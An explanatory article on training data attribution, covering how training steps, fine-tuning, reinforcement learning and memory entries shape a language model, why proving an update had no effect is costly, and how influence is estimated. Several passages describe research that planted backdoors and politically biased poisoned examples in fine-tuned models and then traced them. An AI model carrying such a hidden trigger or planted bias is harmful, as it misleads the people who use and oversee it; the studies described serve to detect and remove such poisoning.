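# Tracing which training and memory updates shaped an AI's behaviour, and showing that others had no effect

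## How training and memory change an AI system

Training data attribution is the study of how particular pieces of training data change what a machine learning model does. A researcher usually starts from an output or habit of a finished model, such as a false statement about a person or a tendency to flatter, and works back to the material that produced it. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into choosing a behaviour to explain, a unit of training data to explain it by, and a measure of influence. The unit can be as small as a token (a word or piece of a word) or as large as a whole domain of text.

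Most work on tracing an AI system's behaviour to its training assumes a fixed dataset, but modern systems change in other ways too. Developers train a system on documents, then on worked examples, then on its own scored attempts at tasks. Many systems also keep written notes from one conversation to the next. A learning event is any one identifiable change, such as a single training example, a whole fine-tuning run or one entry in a memory store. People want to know which events caused a behaviour, and they also want proof that some event had no effect on it. Proving that an event had no effect is much harder than finding the events that did, in large part because of how training works.

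### Parameters, loss and the training step

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. A large model has billions of them. Training improves them using the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on an example. For language models, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. It is zero if that probability is 1 and large if it is tiny.

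The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent moves each parameter a little way against its slope. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, write one step as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch of examples used in that step, $\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $z$, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Large models mostly use refinements of this rule that rescale the gradient, but the shape is the same. The detail that matters most for attribution is easy to miss. The gradient depends on $\theta_t$, so what an example does to the model depends on where all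 the earlier examples left it.

Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. They also fix a random seed, a number that determines the random choices in a run. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for instance, the seed set the starting values of the newly added parameters and the order of the data, while everything else stayed the same. Different seeds produce different models, and so can small differences in how hardware rounds and adds numbers. It therefore helps to distinguish a training run, a single execution that produces one model, from a training procedure, the recipe that can produce a range of possible models.

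### The learning events in a language model's history

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), is a useful example because AI2 released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. The pretraining mix contains 3.87 billion documents, or about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and mathematics (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Two shorter stages of next-token prediction follow, one with denser material on mathematics, code and question answering, and one with long documents. The result is a base model. It continues text fluently, but according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it is generally not yet suited to specific practical uses.

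Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on much less data. In supervised fine-tuning, each event is a prompt paired with a good response. The training step stays the same, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives an objective that counts only the response tokens, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. Olmo 3 then goes through a round of preference tuning, where each event is a pair of responses, one better than the other.

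In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, called rollouts, instead of copying example answers. Each rollout receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score may reflect human preferences or a check of whether the answer is correct, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes for mathematics and code. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 as two separate workloads, a generator that produces rollouts and a trainer that computes updates from them.

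In this loop, unlike in training on documents, one event alters both the model and its future training data, because a rollout changes the parameters and the changed parameters produce the next rollouts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) illustrates the problem with a learner that chooses between two options, observes a reward, updates, and chooses again. An experimenter who cancels the first update can either replay the second choice exactly as it happened or let the altered learner choose afresh. The two experiments give the same result with a fixed dataset but can differ in reinforcement learning. Rege constructs a case where an event looks helpful under replay but is harmful once the later data is allowed to change. He also proves that, in general, no amount of replay information is enough to determine an event's effect when later data can change.

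Training may continue after release. A customer may fine-tune the model on company documents, or a developer may apply a knowledge edit, which changes selected parameters to try to replace one fact with another.

Entries in an external memory are different in kind, because they leave the parameters alone. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, give a formula for the system's output $y$ that comes, in simplified notation, to

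$$y \sim f_\theta\big(x,\; R(M, q)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the current input together with any other working state, $M$ is the memory store, and $R$ fetches the entries that match a query $q$. The model $f_\theta$ receives the fetched entries along with the rest of the input, often because the system pastes them into the prompt. An entry affects an output as part of the input and does not change the parameters $\theta$. Someone can delete an entry from the store, but its content may remain in a summary that the system wrote before the deletion.

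### Why an event's effect is hard to see afterwards

There is no equivalent of that deletion for parameters, and a toy case shows why. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ that starts at 0, a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$ on an example with value $y$, and a learning rate of 0.5. The gradient is $\theta - y$, so each step moves $\theta$ halfway to $y$. Training on example A with value 4 and then on example B with value 8 takes $\theta$ from 0 to 2 to 5. Training on B alone takes it from 0 to 4. A's step moved $\theta$ by 2, but A's effect on the final result is only 1, because B's step would have been larger without it. If B comes first, it takes $\theta$ to 4, which is A's value, so A's gradient is zero and leaving A out changes nothing. The same example in the same dataset therefore has an effect of 1 or 0 depending on the order of training.

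For a real model, Wang and colleagues give an approximation to how the final parameters would shift if example $z$ had been missing from step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps:

$$\eta_s \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

$H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step $k$ (its curvature), and $I$ is the identity matrix. Every later step multiplies the original effect by one more factor. The toy case has one such factor, 0.5, which turns the 2 into a 1, whereas pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took more than half a million steps. The effect also depends on the later data. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, an early text on quantum computing has less effect on the final model if many similar texts follow it than if it remains one of the few on that subject.

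In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how including a document in training changes the probability a model assigns to its text. They reran an official 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier AI2 model with a billion parameters, from the released checkpoint and with the released data order. The only planned change was to swap in 7,814 new documents, each chosen by coin flip from a matched pair. They used AI2's own run, which had the same seed but lacked those documents, for comparison. For texts that appeared once and were new to the model, inclusion raised the log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to the held-out document in the pair, which makes each token about 2 percent more probable.

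That average is solid, but anyone who has only the finished model would miss how the effects changed during training. Documents inserted early in the stage left a large mark, but at most 21 percent of its measured peak survived to the end. Documents inserted late left a smaller mark, because the learning rate had fallen by then, but 82 percent of it remained. The two trends nearly cancelled, so the effects of early and late documents looked much alike at the last checkpoint, and someone examining only that checkpoint would have wrongly concluded that the model forgets nothing. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the training path carries information that a final checkpoint erases.

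Training on some documents can also change a model's results on related documents that were never in the data. Physics and mathematics papers from arXiv that Banaei and colleagues had left out of both runs gained 0.0421 per token in the altered model, apparently because other arXiv papers had been included. Including a paper itself added another 0.0232. Someone who only compared the two models on one paper could easily attribute the effect of other papers to that one. On average, 89 percent of the effect remained after later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it shifted between documents, and the correlation between a pair's effect before and after was only 0.32.

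### Leave-one-out retraining and what it costs

What the twin model supplied is an answer to a counterfactual question: what would the model do had this event not happened? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put that question at the centre of modern attribution research. The direct way to answer it is leave-one-out retraining. Train on the full dataset $D$, train again on $D$ without the example $z$, and compare some measured behaviour $f$ of the two models:

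$$f(\mathcal{A}(D)) - f(\mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{z\}))$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure. The difference is, roughly, the example's influence, and an example with an influence below some stated size is inert. Since $\mathcal{A}$ is random, one pair of runs is a shaky basis for either verdict. Removing an example shifts a whole distribution of models, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) stresses, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) warns that the effect on any single run may be noisy and idiosyncratic. A narrower version of the test keeps the seed, the data order and everything else fixed and drops the example only from the step that used it. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) takes this version as its target. It has a definite answer, but the answer belongs to that one run.

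For small models all this is practical. Koh and Liang checked their estimates against actual retraining for 500 images in a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a large language model the sums are hopeless. Ettinger and colleagues put the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices. One retraining for each of 3.87 billion documents would then cost

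$$3.87 \times 10^9 \times \$2.75 \times 10^6 \approx \$1.1 \times 10^{16}$$

which is on the order of a hundred times the world's yearly economic output, and would keep the cluster busy for some 590 million years. One can quibble with the inputs. The bill includes searches for good settings that nobody would need to repeat, and the run stopped after 5.5 trillion of the planned 5.9 trillion tokens. Counting only the main pretraining phase and only the share of documents it reached still leaves about $7 quadrillion. Removing documents a thousand at a time brings the full figure down to some $11 trillion, at the price of not knowing which of the thousand mattered. And Olmo 3 is a cheap model: *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about twice the cost for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from 2024.

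Rerunning training without a given event costs far less if the event came late, because the rerun can start from the last checkpoint before it. AI2 made Olmo 3.1 Think by extending its best reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 processors. Rerunning that extension without one rollout from its start would cost about $226,000 at the same rental price. Leaving out a memory entry costs about as much as asking the question again. The high cost of retraining has driven researchers to methods that estimate influence without it. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) notes that these methods were developed around pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, leaving a gap in reinforcement learning.

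### Who wants to know

A developer trying to find out why a model misbehaves needs only a shortlist of possible causes. If the list includes the real cause, the wrong entries hardly matter, and the developer can test the list by removing the suspected causes and repeating one stage of training, or by training a smaller model. However, Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, giving it more weight and replacing part of the data mix are different interventions, so an estimate of the effect of one does not justify using another.

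Some people need to know that one particular event has no effect above some size on any output they care about. One might be a person who has asked a company to remove their medical records from a model, and another an auditor who must confirm that last week's update for billing questions didn't change the medical advice. A list of the most influential documents doesn't help them, and they may have good reason to distrust whoever supplies the evidence. Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen data without retraining from scratch, shows that such evidence can be unreliable. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) applied several unlearning methods to versions of a small Llama model trained from five different seeds. With some methods, the scores for individual seeds covered nearly the whole possible range, so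 a company could report success or failure depending on which seed it used.

Changing the seed sometimes has little effect. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, two official runs with different seeds gave very similar probabilities to unseen text, probably because an average over thousands of tokens varies much less than a test score. But the variation between seeds for a given behaviour, however small, limits what a null result can show. If two models differ by no more than two runs of the same recipe would, the event may have had no effect, or its effect may be smaller than the noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calls this variation the noise floor. It is hard to measure for large models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes retraining with different seeds as too expensive and instead uses the variation between the last few checkpoints of one run.

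More runs make it possible to rule out smaller effects, but only slowly, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Ten runs of Olmo 3 with a document and ten without it would cost $55 million. Halving the smallest effect that those runs could rule out would take four times as many runs, which would cost $220 million for one document.

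## What "influenced" and "inert" mean

A learning event influenced a model if training with the event and training without it lead to different behaviour. That sounds complete, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that it leaves three choices open: which behaviour to measure, what to change about the event, and what kind of training follows the change. If the change is removal and the training is a full rerun, their definition comes, up to its sign, to the leave-one-out difference, averaged over all the runs that the training procedure could produce:

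$$I(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathcal{A}(D))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{e\}))\big]$$

Here $e$ is the event, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, and the other symbols mean what they did before.

Li and colleagues tested how much the open choices matter by training a classifier on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Their ranking of training examples by influence changed when they measured the model's raw score for a class instead of its loss, and when they gave an example extra weight instead of removing it. A ranking based on one further training step was almost uncorrelated with one based on re-optimising the whole model. Estimation error could not explain these differences, because the classifier was simple enough for them to compute effects accurately.

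Whether a search finds a cause can depend on which output it examines. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions and planted a backdoor, using poisoned examples that taught it to give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. The backdoor worked on 80.9 percent of such prompts. They then searched for the poisoned examples with TracIn, which compares gradients at saved checkpoints. TracIn scored 0.872 when applied to the model's score for the answer itself, on a detection measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.1. It scored 0.104 when applied to the loss on the accompanying explanation. Removing the highest-ranked 10 percent of the data under the answer score cut the backdoor's success rate to about 5 percent, which shows that those examples were responsible.

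### What a claim of inertness has to fix

One output is enough to establish influence. If removing an event reliably changes the answer to a single prompt, the event influenced the model, and a million unchanged answers to other prompts don't alter that. Inertness is a claim about every output in scope, so one counterexample refutes it and tests support it only as far as they reach. Written out, an event $e$ is inert if

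$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_q(\mathcal{A}_t(C \cup \{e\}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f_q(\mathcal{A}_t(C))\big]\Big| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } q \text{ in } Q$$

Anyone who claims that an update influenced behaviour or was inert has to specify the set of outputs $Q$, the size $\varepsilon$ below which a change does not count, whether the claim concerns one run or an average over the whole procedure, the other data $C$, and the time $t$ of measurement.

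An auditor might have to confirm that last week's update for billing questions did not change a model's medical advice. The auditor has to decide whether medical advice includes answers to billing questions that mention a symptom, since those prompts are where trouble is most likely. The auditor also has to decide how large a change to tolerate. A shift of one percentage point in how often the model suggests seeing a doctor may be harmless, but the same shift in how often it recommends a fatal dose would be a disaster. The customer uses one particular model and may not care what the training procedure does on average. The claim that medical advice is unchanged may also stop being true after the next update.

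### A model that learns an average

A very small model shows all five at work. It learns the mean of its training data, which are the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 8, so it learns 4. Take the 4 away and the mean of the other three is still 4. In general, removing a value $x$ from $n$ numbers with mean $m$ moves the mean by

$$\frac{m - x}{n - 1}$$

which is zero exactly when $x$ equals the mean. The 4 looks inert.

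If the 8 has already been removed, the mean of 1, 3 and 4 is 2.67, and removing the 4 lowers it to 2. The effect of removing the 4 is therefore 0 or 0.67, depending on whether the 8 is present. Even at 0.67, the 4 would count as inert if $\varepsilon$ had been set at 1, but not at 0.5.

The verdict changes if the output is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is 6.5 with the 4 and 8.67 without it. If the 8 is removed, the variance is 1.56 with the 4 and 1 without it. So the 4 lowers the variance when the 8 is present and raises it when the 8 is absent. Removing the 4 changes the variance whichever of the other numbers remain, as long as at least one does.

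Suppose each run skips one of its numbers at random. With the 4 in the dataset, the four possible runs learn 5, 4.33, 4 and 2.67. Without it, the three possible runs learn 5.5, 4.5 and 2. Both sets of results average 4, so the 4 is inert for the average output of the procedure. But it does change individual runs. A run that skips the 8 learns 2.67 with the 4 and 2 without it, and a run that skips the 1 learns 5 with the 4 and 5.5 without it.

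Finally, suppose the original model, with no skipping, goes on learning and its next number is 10. The model that trained on the 4 moves to 5.2, and the model that did not moves to 5.5. Their means were the same before the 10 arrived, but updating a running mean also requires a count of the numbers so far, and their counts were 4 and 3. Removing the 4 had already changed the count, which nobody could detect by checking only the mean. Any next number other than 4 would have made the two means differ.

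### Duplicates, overdetermination and joint effects

Whether a document has influence depends on the other training data, and this causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose two documents state the same obscure fact and the model needs only one of them to learn it. The model still learns the fact if either document is removed, but not if both are. A company that tested each document separately, found both inert and deleted both would lose a fact it meant to keep.

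The opposite arrangement is also possible. One document defines a term, another uses it in a rule, and the model can answer a certain question only if it has been trained on both. Either document would be inert if added to a dataset that lacked the other. The table compares the two arrangements, with 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

| | Either document is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
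| Effect of removing one document | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single effects | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each document | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility of each | 1/2 | 1 |

The sum is wrong in both columns, which matters because many methods estimate a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that such additive scores can over-count near-duplicates when used to select an influential group. One remedy is to add a term for each pair of examples, which in this table would be +1 for the duplicates and −1 for the joint pair. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) does this and reports that, across six combinations of dataset and model, its estimates match the results of actually removing groups much better than those of earlier influence-based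 methods. Influence can also be defined for groups from the start. *GUDA* (2026) does this for image generators by comparing a model trained on everything with one trained without a whole group, such as an artistic style.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average difference an example makes when it joins the others in a random order. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026), the training data fall into clusters of interchangeable points, and one point is enough to cover its cluster. If every cluster has at least two points, leave-one-out gives every point a score of exactly zero. The Shapley value of a point is $\rho/m$, where $\rho$ is the loss from leaving its cluster uncovered and $m$ is the number of points in the cluster. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same pattern in a classifier with eight training points, where only the point that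 is alone in its cluster gets a non-zero leave-one-out score.

That makes the Shapley value a fair way to divide credit or payment among the owners of duplicate documents, but a poor guide to deletion. Each document gets one half in both columns of the table, even though deleting one does no harm in the first case and severe harm in the second.

Philosophers call the duplicate case overdetermination. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains why Lewis took such dependence to be sufficient for causation but not necessary. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw plainly caused the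 bottle to break, even though the breaking didn't depend on it.

Training can produce the same structure. If a model learns a fact from one document, its loss on a second document with the same fact may be close to zero, so the second document hardly changes the parameters. Someone who follows the training steps will credit the first document, but a model retrained without it will still know the fact, because it will learn it from the second. Philosophers who use explicit causal models handle Suzy's case by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed and removing Suzy's throw. An experimenter could likewise remove the first document and replay the second document's tiny update exactly as it happened, and the model would no longer know the fact.

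When both rocks hit the bottle together, holding things as they were does not help, and the theories disagree. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) discusses two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest that either match alone would burn down. It counts each match as a cause, because the fire would depend on it if the other match were absent. Under the later definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the cause in cases like this is the two events together, not either one alone. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) spells this out for a match and a lightning strike. Lewis thought that we have no clear judgement about such cases, so they make bad tests of a theory.

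Attribution research doesn't have to choose one definition, because they suit different purposes. The later definition is useful for planning a deletion because it shows that the pair must be considered together. For assigning credit, a measure of degree may be better. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, point out that a voter seems less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) measures responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on the voter. Five other votes must switch before an 11–0 result depends on any one voter, so each voter gets 1/6, while each member of a 6–5 majority gets 1. By the same formula, each of six copies of a document gets 1/6.

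Memory entries raise the same problem. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures the influence of information in a prompt by withholding it and sampling new answers. It calls the result dependence rather than reliance, because the test counts information as non-influential if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway.

There is evidence from real training data that an example's effect can depend on which other examples are present. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) examined which training examples an attacker can most easily recognise as part of a model's training set. Removing the most exposed examples and retraining exposed others that had seemed safe. Measurement noise does not explain this, since the exposure scores had a correlation of 0.9998. A claim that an example is inert whatever else is in the data would have to hold for every subset of the other examples.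 The four-number dataset has eight such subsets, while for the pretraining data of Olmo 3 the number of subsets has more than a billion digits.

### No effect found, or an effect below a limit

Even with all five choices made, a test can only sample the outputs. Suppose a tester has two models, one trained with an event and one without, and compares their answers to 300 random prompts. To keep chance out of it, both models always give their most probable answer. All 300 answers match. If the true share of prompts with a changed answer is $\pi$, the probability of seeing no change in $n$ prompts is $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*:

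$$\pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 prompts the limit is 0.99 percent, so the tester can say the event probably changes fewer than one answer in a hundred. On a service that handles a million prompts a day, the event could still change almost 10,000 answers daily.

A test with random prompts can also miss a trigger. If an event changes the answer to one prompt in 10,000, a test with 300 random prompts will miss it 97 percent of the time. Lowering the upper limit on the rate of changed answers to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts with no change among them. Random prompts are very unlikely to reveal a backdoor that responds to one odd string of characters. The limit on the overall rate would be correct, but the tester still wouldn't know whether the event changed the answers to prompts containing that string.

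Drug researchers have worked with this problem for decades. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases of a suspected side effect does not show that a treatment is free of it. The strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that one can apply the limit to subgroups. If only 20 of the 300 prompts were medical, the upper limit for medical prompts is 14 percent.

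The upper limit across runs has to be calculated separately from the limit across prompts. Testing one pair of models on 300 prompts gives a sample of 300 prompts but only one pair of runs. If the question is how often the procedure would produce a pair that differs, $n$ is 1 and the upper limit is 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing. Small samples are also a problem for memory entries. *Did the Model Use That?* draws four answers with each piece of information withheld, so if all four were unchanged, the upper limit on the rate of change would still be 53 percent.

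Many behaviours are a matter of degree, such as the probability of a certain answer or the score on a test. For these, the usual mistake is to find no statistically significant difference between two averages and report that there was no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misreadings in science. A non-significant result can mean that the effect is tiny, or that the study was too small or noisy to detect it.

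Equivalence testing distinguishes a negligible effect from an inconclusive result. The researcher first states the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 points in either direction. One test then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is +3 or more, and another tries to reject the hypothesis that it is −3 or less. If both hypotheses are rejected, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies between those bounds. At the usual 5 percent level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within them. In an example from Tomek and colleagues, the difference in heart rate between two small groups was not significant (p = 0.28), but the data did not establish equivalence within 3 beats per minute either, so the result was inconclusive. In a large study, an effect can differ significantly from zero and still be too small to matter.

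The cost depends on statistical power, the probability that a study reaches the conclusion it should. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives an approximate formula for the number of observations in each group:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_{\beta/2})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the bound, measured in standard deviations, and the two $z$ values depend on the error rates the researcher accepts. If the true effect is zero, ruling out effects of half a standard deviation with a 5 percent error rate and 80 percent power takes 70 observations per group, while ruling out effects of a tenth of a standard deviation takes 1,713.

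For a claim about a training procedure, each observation is a complete training run. Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million to train. At that price per run, showing that one document's effect is smaller than half a standard deviation of the variation between runs would cost $385 million, and showing that it is smaller than a tenth would cost $9.4 billion. Ten runs with the document and ten without would rule out only effects larger than about 1.3 standard deviations. Giving each pair of runs the same seed can reduce the cost if it makes their results correlated.

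Showing that an event was inert across many outputs is even harder, because every equivalence test has to succeed. With 80 percent power on each of 20 independent outputs, a truly inert event would pass all 20 tests only about 1 percent of the time. Someone looking for influence has the opposite problem, because testing enough outputs will eventually turn up a difference by chance.

Drug regulators set the bound by convention. They treat two drugs as equivalent only if the confidence interval for the ratio between them falls within 0.80 and 1.25. Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no theoretical or practical basis for a bound should use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That may be reasonable in exploratory research, but it would be a bad rule for an audit, because a company that spent less on testing would get a wider bound and could call larger effects negligible.

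### f-influence: influence as a hypothesis test

So far, influence has meant a difference between averages. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) argues that an average is not enough when training is random. Suppose that removing one training example, $d_1$, always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percent, while removing another, $d_2$, raises it by 1 percent with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is the same, but a developer who trains once has a 90 percent chance of gaining more by removing $d_1$. A developer who trains 20 models and keeps the best has an 88 percent chance of getting the full 1 percent gain by removing $d_2$.

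Their alternative is to ask how easily someone could tell from the results whether a set of examples $S$ was in the training data. Imagine training many times with $S$ and many times without it, and recording a number $\ell$, such as the loss on a test question, after each run. This gives two distributions, $P$ with $S$ and $Q$ without it. A tester sees one value of $\ell$ and has to guess which distribution it came from. The tester can wrongly conclude that $S$ was missing, with probability $\alpha$, or wrongly conclude that it was present, with probability $\beta$. The trade-off curve gives the smallest possible $\beta$ for each $\alpha$:

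$$T(P,Q)(\alpha) = \inf\{\beta_\phi : \alpha_\phi \le \alpha\}$$

where $\phi$ ranges over all possible decision rules. This curve is the f-influence of $S$. If $P$ and $Q$ are identical, the best anyone can do is guess, and $\beta = 1 - \alpha$. The curves for $d_1$ and $d_2$ cross, so neither example is more influential in every respect.

Curves are awkward to rank, and Panda and colleagues reduce them to one number. If the curve is the one for two bell curves of equal width whose centres are $\mu$ standard deviations apart, then

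$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With $\mu = 1$ and a 5 percent rate of false alarms, a tester would notice the absence of $S$ about 26 percent of the time. To justify the simplification, they prove that the combined effect of many steps approaches this bell-curve form if each step contributes very little. The condition may fail for an event that acts in one decisive step, and the theorem then gives no reason to expect a bell curve.

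They also borrow a composition bound from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a model can reveal about any one example. If $S$ has influence $\mu$ on each of $k$ steps, its influence on the whole run is at most $\mu\sqrt{k}$. Inertness is easier to prove with this bound than with one proportional to $k$, but the requirement is still demanding. Suppose $S$ could appear in any of half a million steps, with an influence of 0.01 on each, enough to raise a tester's detection rate in a single step from 5 percent to 5.1 percent. The bound for the whole run is then about 7, which allows almost perfect detection. Keeping the total below 0.1 would require an influence below about 0.00014 per step.

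Training hundreds of models with and without $S$ would take far too much compute, so the f-INE algorithm estimates $\mu$ without retraining. It trains a model on the full dataset, along with an auxiliary model used to remove shared trends. At regular intervals, it measures how closely the gradient for the test question aligns with the gradient for a random batch that includes $S$, and does the same for a batch without $S$. The two sets of measurements stand in for $P$ and $Q$. The algorithm tries every threshold for telling them apart and keeps the largest resulting $\mu$.

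This shortcut is clever, but it measures a different quantity. Both models train on $S$ throughout, so the algorithm never measures a model trained without it. The composition bound requires a limit on the influence of each step from every state the model might have been in, whereas the algorithm measures only the states that one run passed through. The algorithm also keeps the largest $\mu$, so noise tends to push scores away from zero. That is tolerable when looking for possible influences but unhelpful when trying to prove there was none.

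f-INE did fairly well as a search tool. Panda and colleagues added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, an instruction-tuning dataset, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. Negative responses rose by 40 percent for Biden and 60 percent for abortion. When they used f-INE to rank the training examples by influence on the Biden questions, the top fifth contained more than 60 percent of the poisoned Biden instructions, against 44 percent for LESS, an established method that averages gradient similarities. One subtle example asked for a short story about Biden's childhood, and the response included remarks about cynicism and division. It scored 2.64 with f-INE but 0.04 with LESS, because its effect appeared at only some checkpoints and was lost in the average. f-INE's scores also varied less between training runs than those of LESS.

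But up to 40 percent of the Biden poison was outside the top fifth, among examples that a developer would tend to trust. The experiment tested only whether planted examples rank high. Testing whether low-ranking examples were safe to ignore would require removing them and training again.

This matters because Panda and colleagues reason that if a tester cannot reject the hypothesis that $S$ was in the training data, then deleting $S$ would probably have no statistically significant effect on $\ell$, "and so we wouldn't miss it". This is partly right for the exact distributions, since if $P$ and $Q$ are the same, deleting $S$ does not change the distribution of $\ell$ across runs. With a finite number of runs, it is the mistake that Tomek and colleagues describe, because a failure to reject may only mean that there were too few runs. For $d_2$, ten retrainings without the example would show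 no gain at all 35 percent of the time.

The conclusion has three limits that more runs would not remove. First, it covers only $\ell$. Deleting the 4 from 1, 3, 4 and 8 leaves the mean unchanged but changes the variance, so a test of the mean alone would not detect the deletion. Second, it covers only deleting $S$ from the data as they stand. Deleting either of two duplicates may have no effect even if deleting both does. Third, $\mu$ measures an effect in units of the noise between runs, so noisier training makes the same effect look smaller. A loss of half a percentage point of accuracy is a $\mu$ of 5 if runs typically vary by a tenth of a point, and 0.1 if they vary by five points, though the loss might matter to a hospital in both cases.

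To make the inference soundly, one would need to state an upper confidence limit on the size of $\mu$, along with the output, the other data and the smallest effect that matters in real units. For bell curves of equal width, $\mu$ equals the standardised difference in Lakens's formula, so showing by retraining that it is below 0.1 would take about 1,713 runs with $S$ and another 1,713 without.

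## How influence is estimated without retraining

Since retraining a large model without one document costs millions of dollars, researchers usually estimate the result instead. The best-known estimate is the influence function, which Koh and Liang borrowed from robust statistics. Researchers calculate how fast the model would start to change if an example's weight in training were gradually reduced. They then assume the model would keep changing at that rate until the weight reached zero, which is equivalent to removing the example.

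### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, z_i)$$

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, and let $\theta_\varepsilon$ be the parameters that minimise $R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta, z)$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original model. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as removing it. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

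$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(\theta_\varepsilon, z) = 0$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\varepsilon$ must be zero as well. At $\varepsilon = 0$ that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$$

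where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, known as the Hessian. Multiplying by $-1/n$ turns this rate into a predicted change in the parameters, and multiplying by the gradient of the measured behaviour $f$ turns that into a predicted change in behaviour:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$$

This is the predicted effect of taking $z$ out. The example's influence is the same number with the opposite sign.

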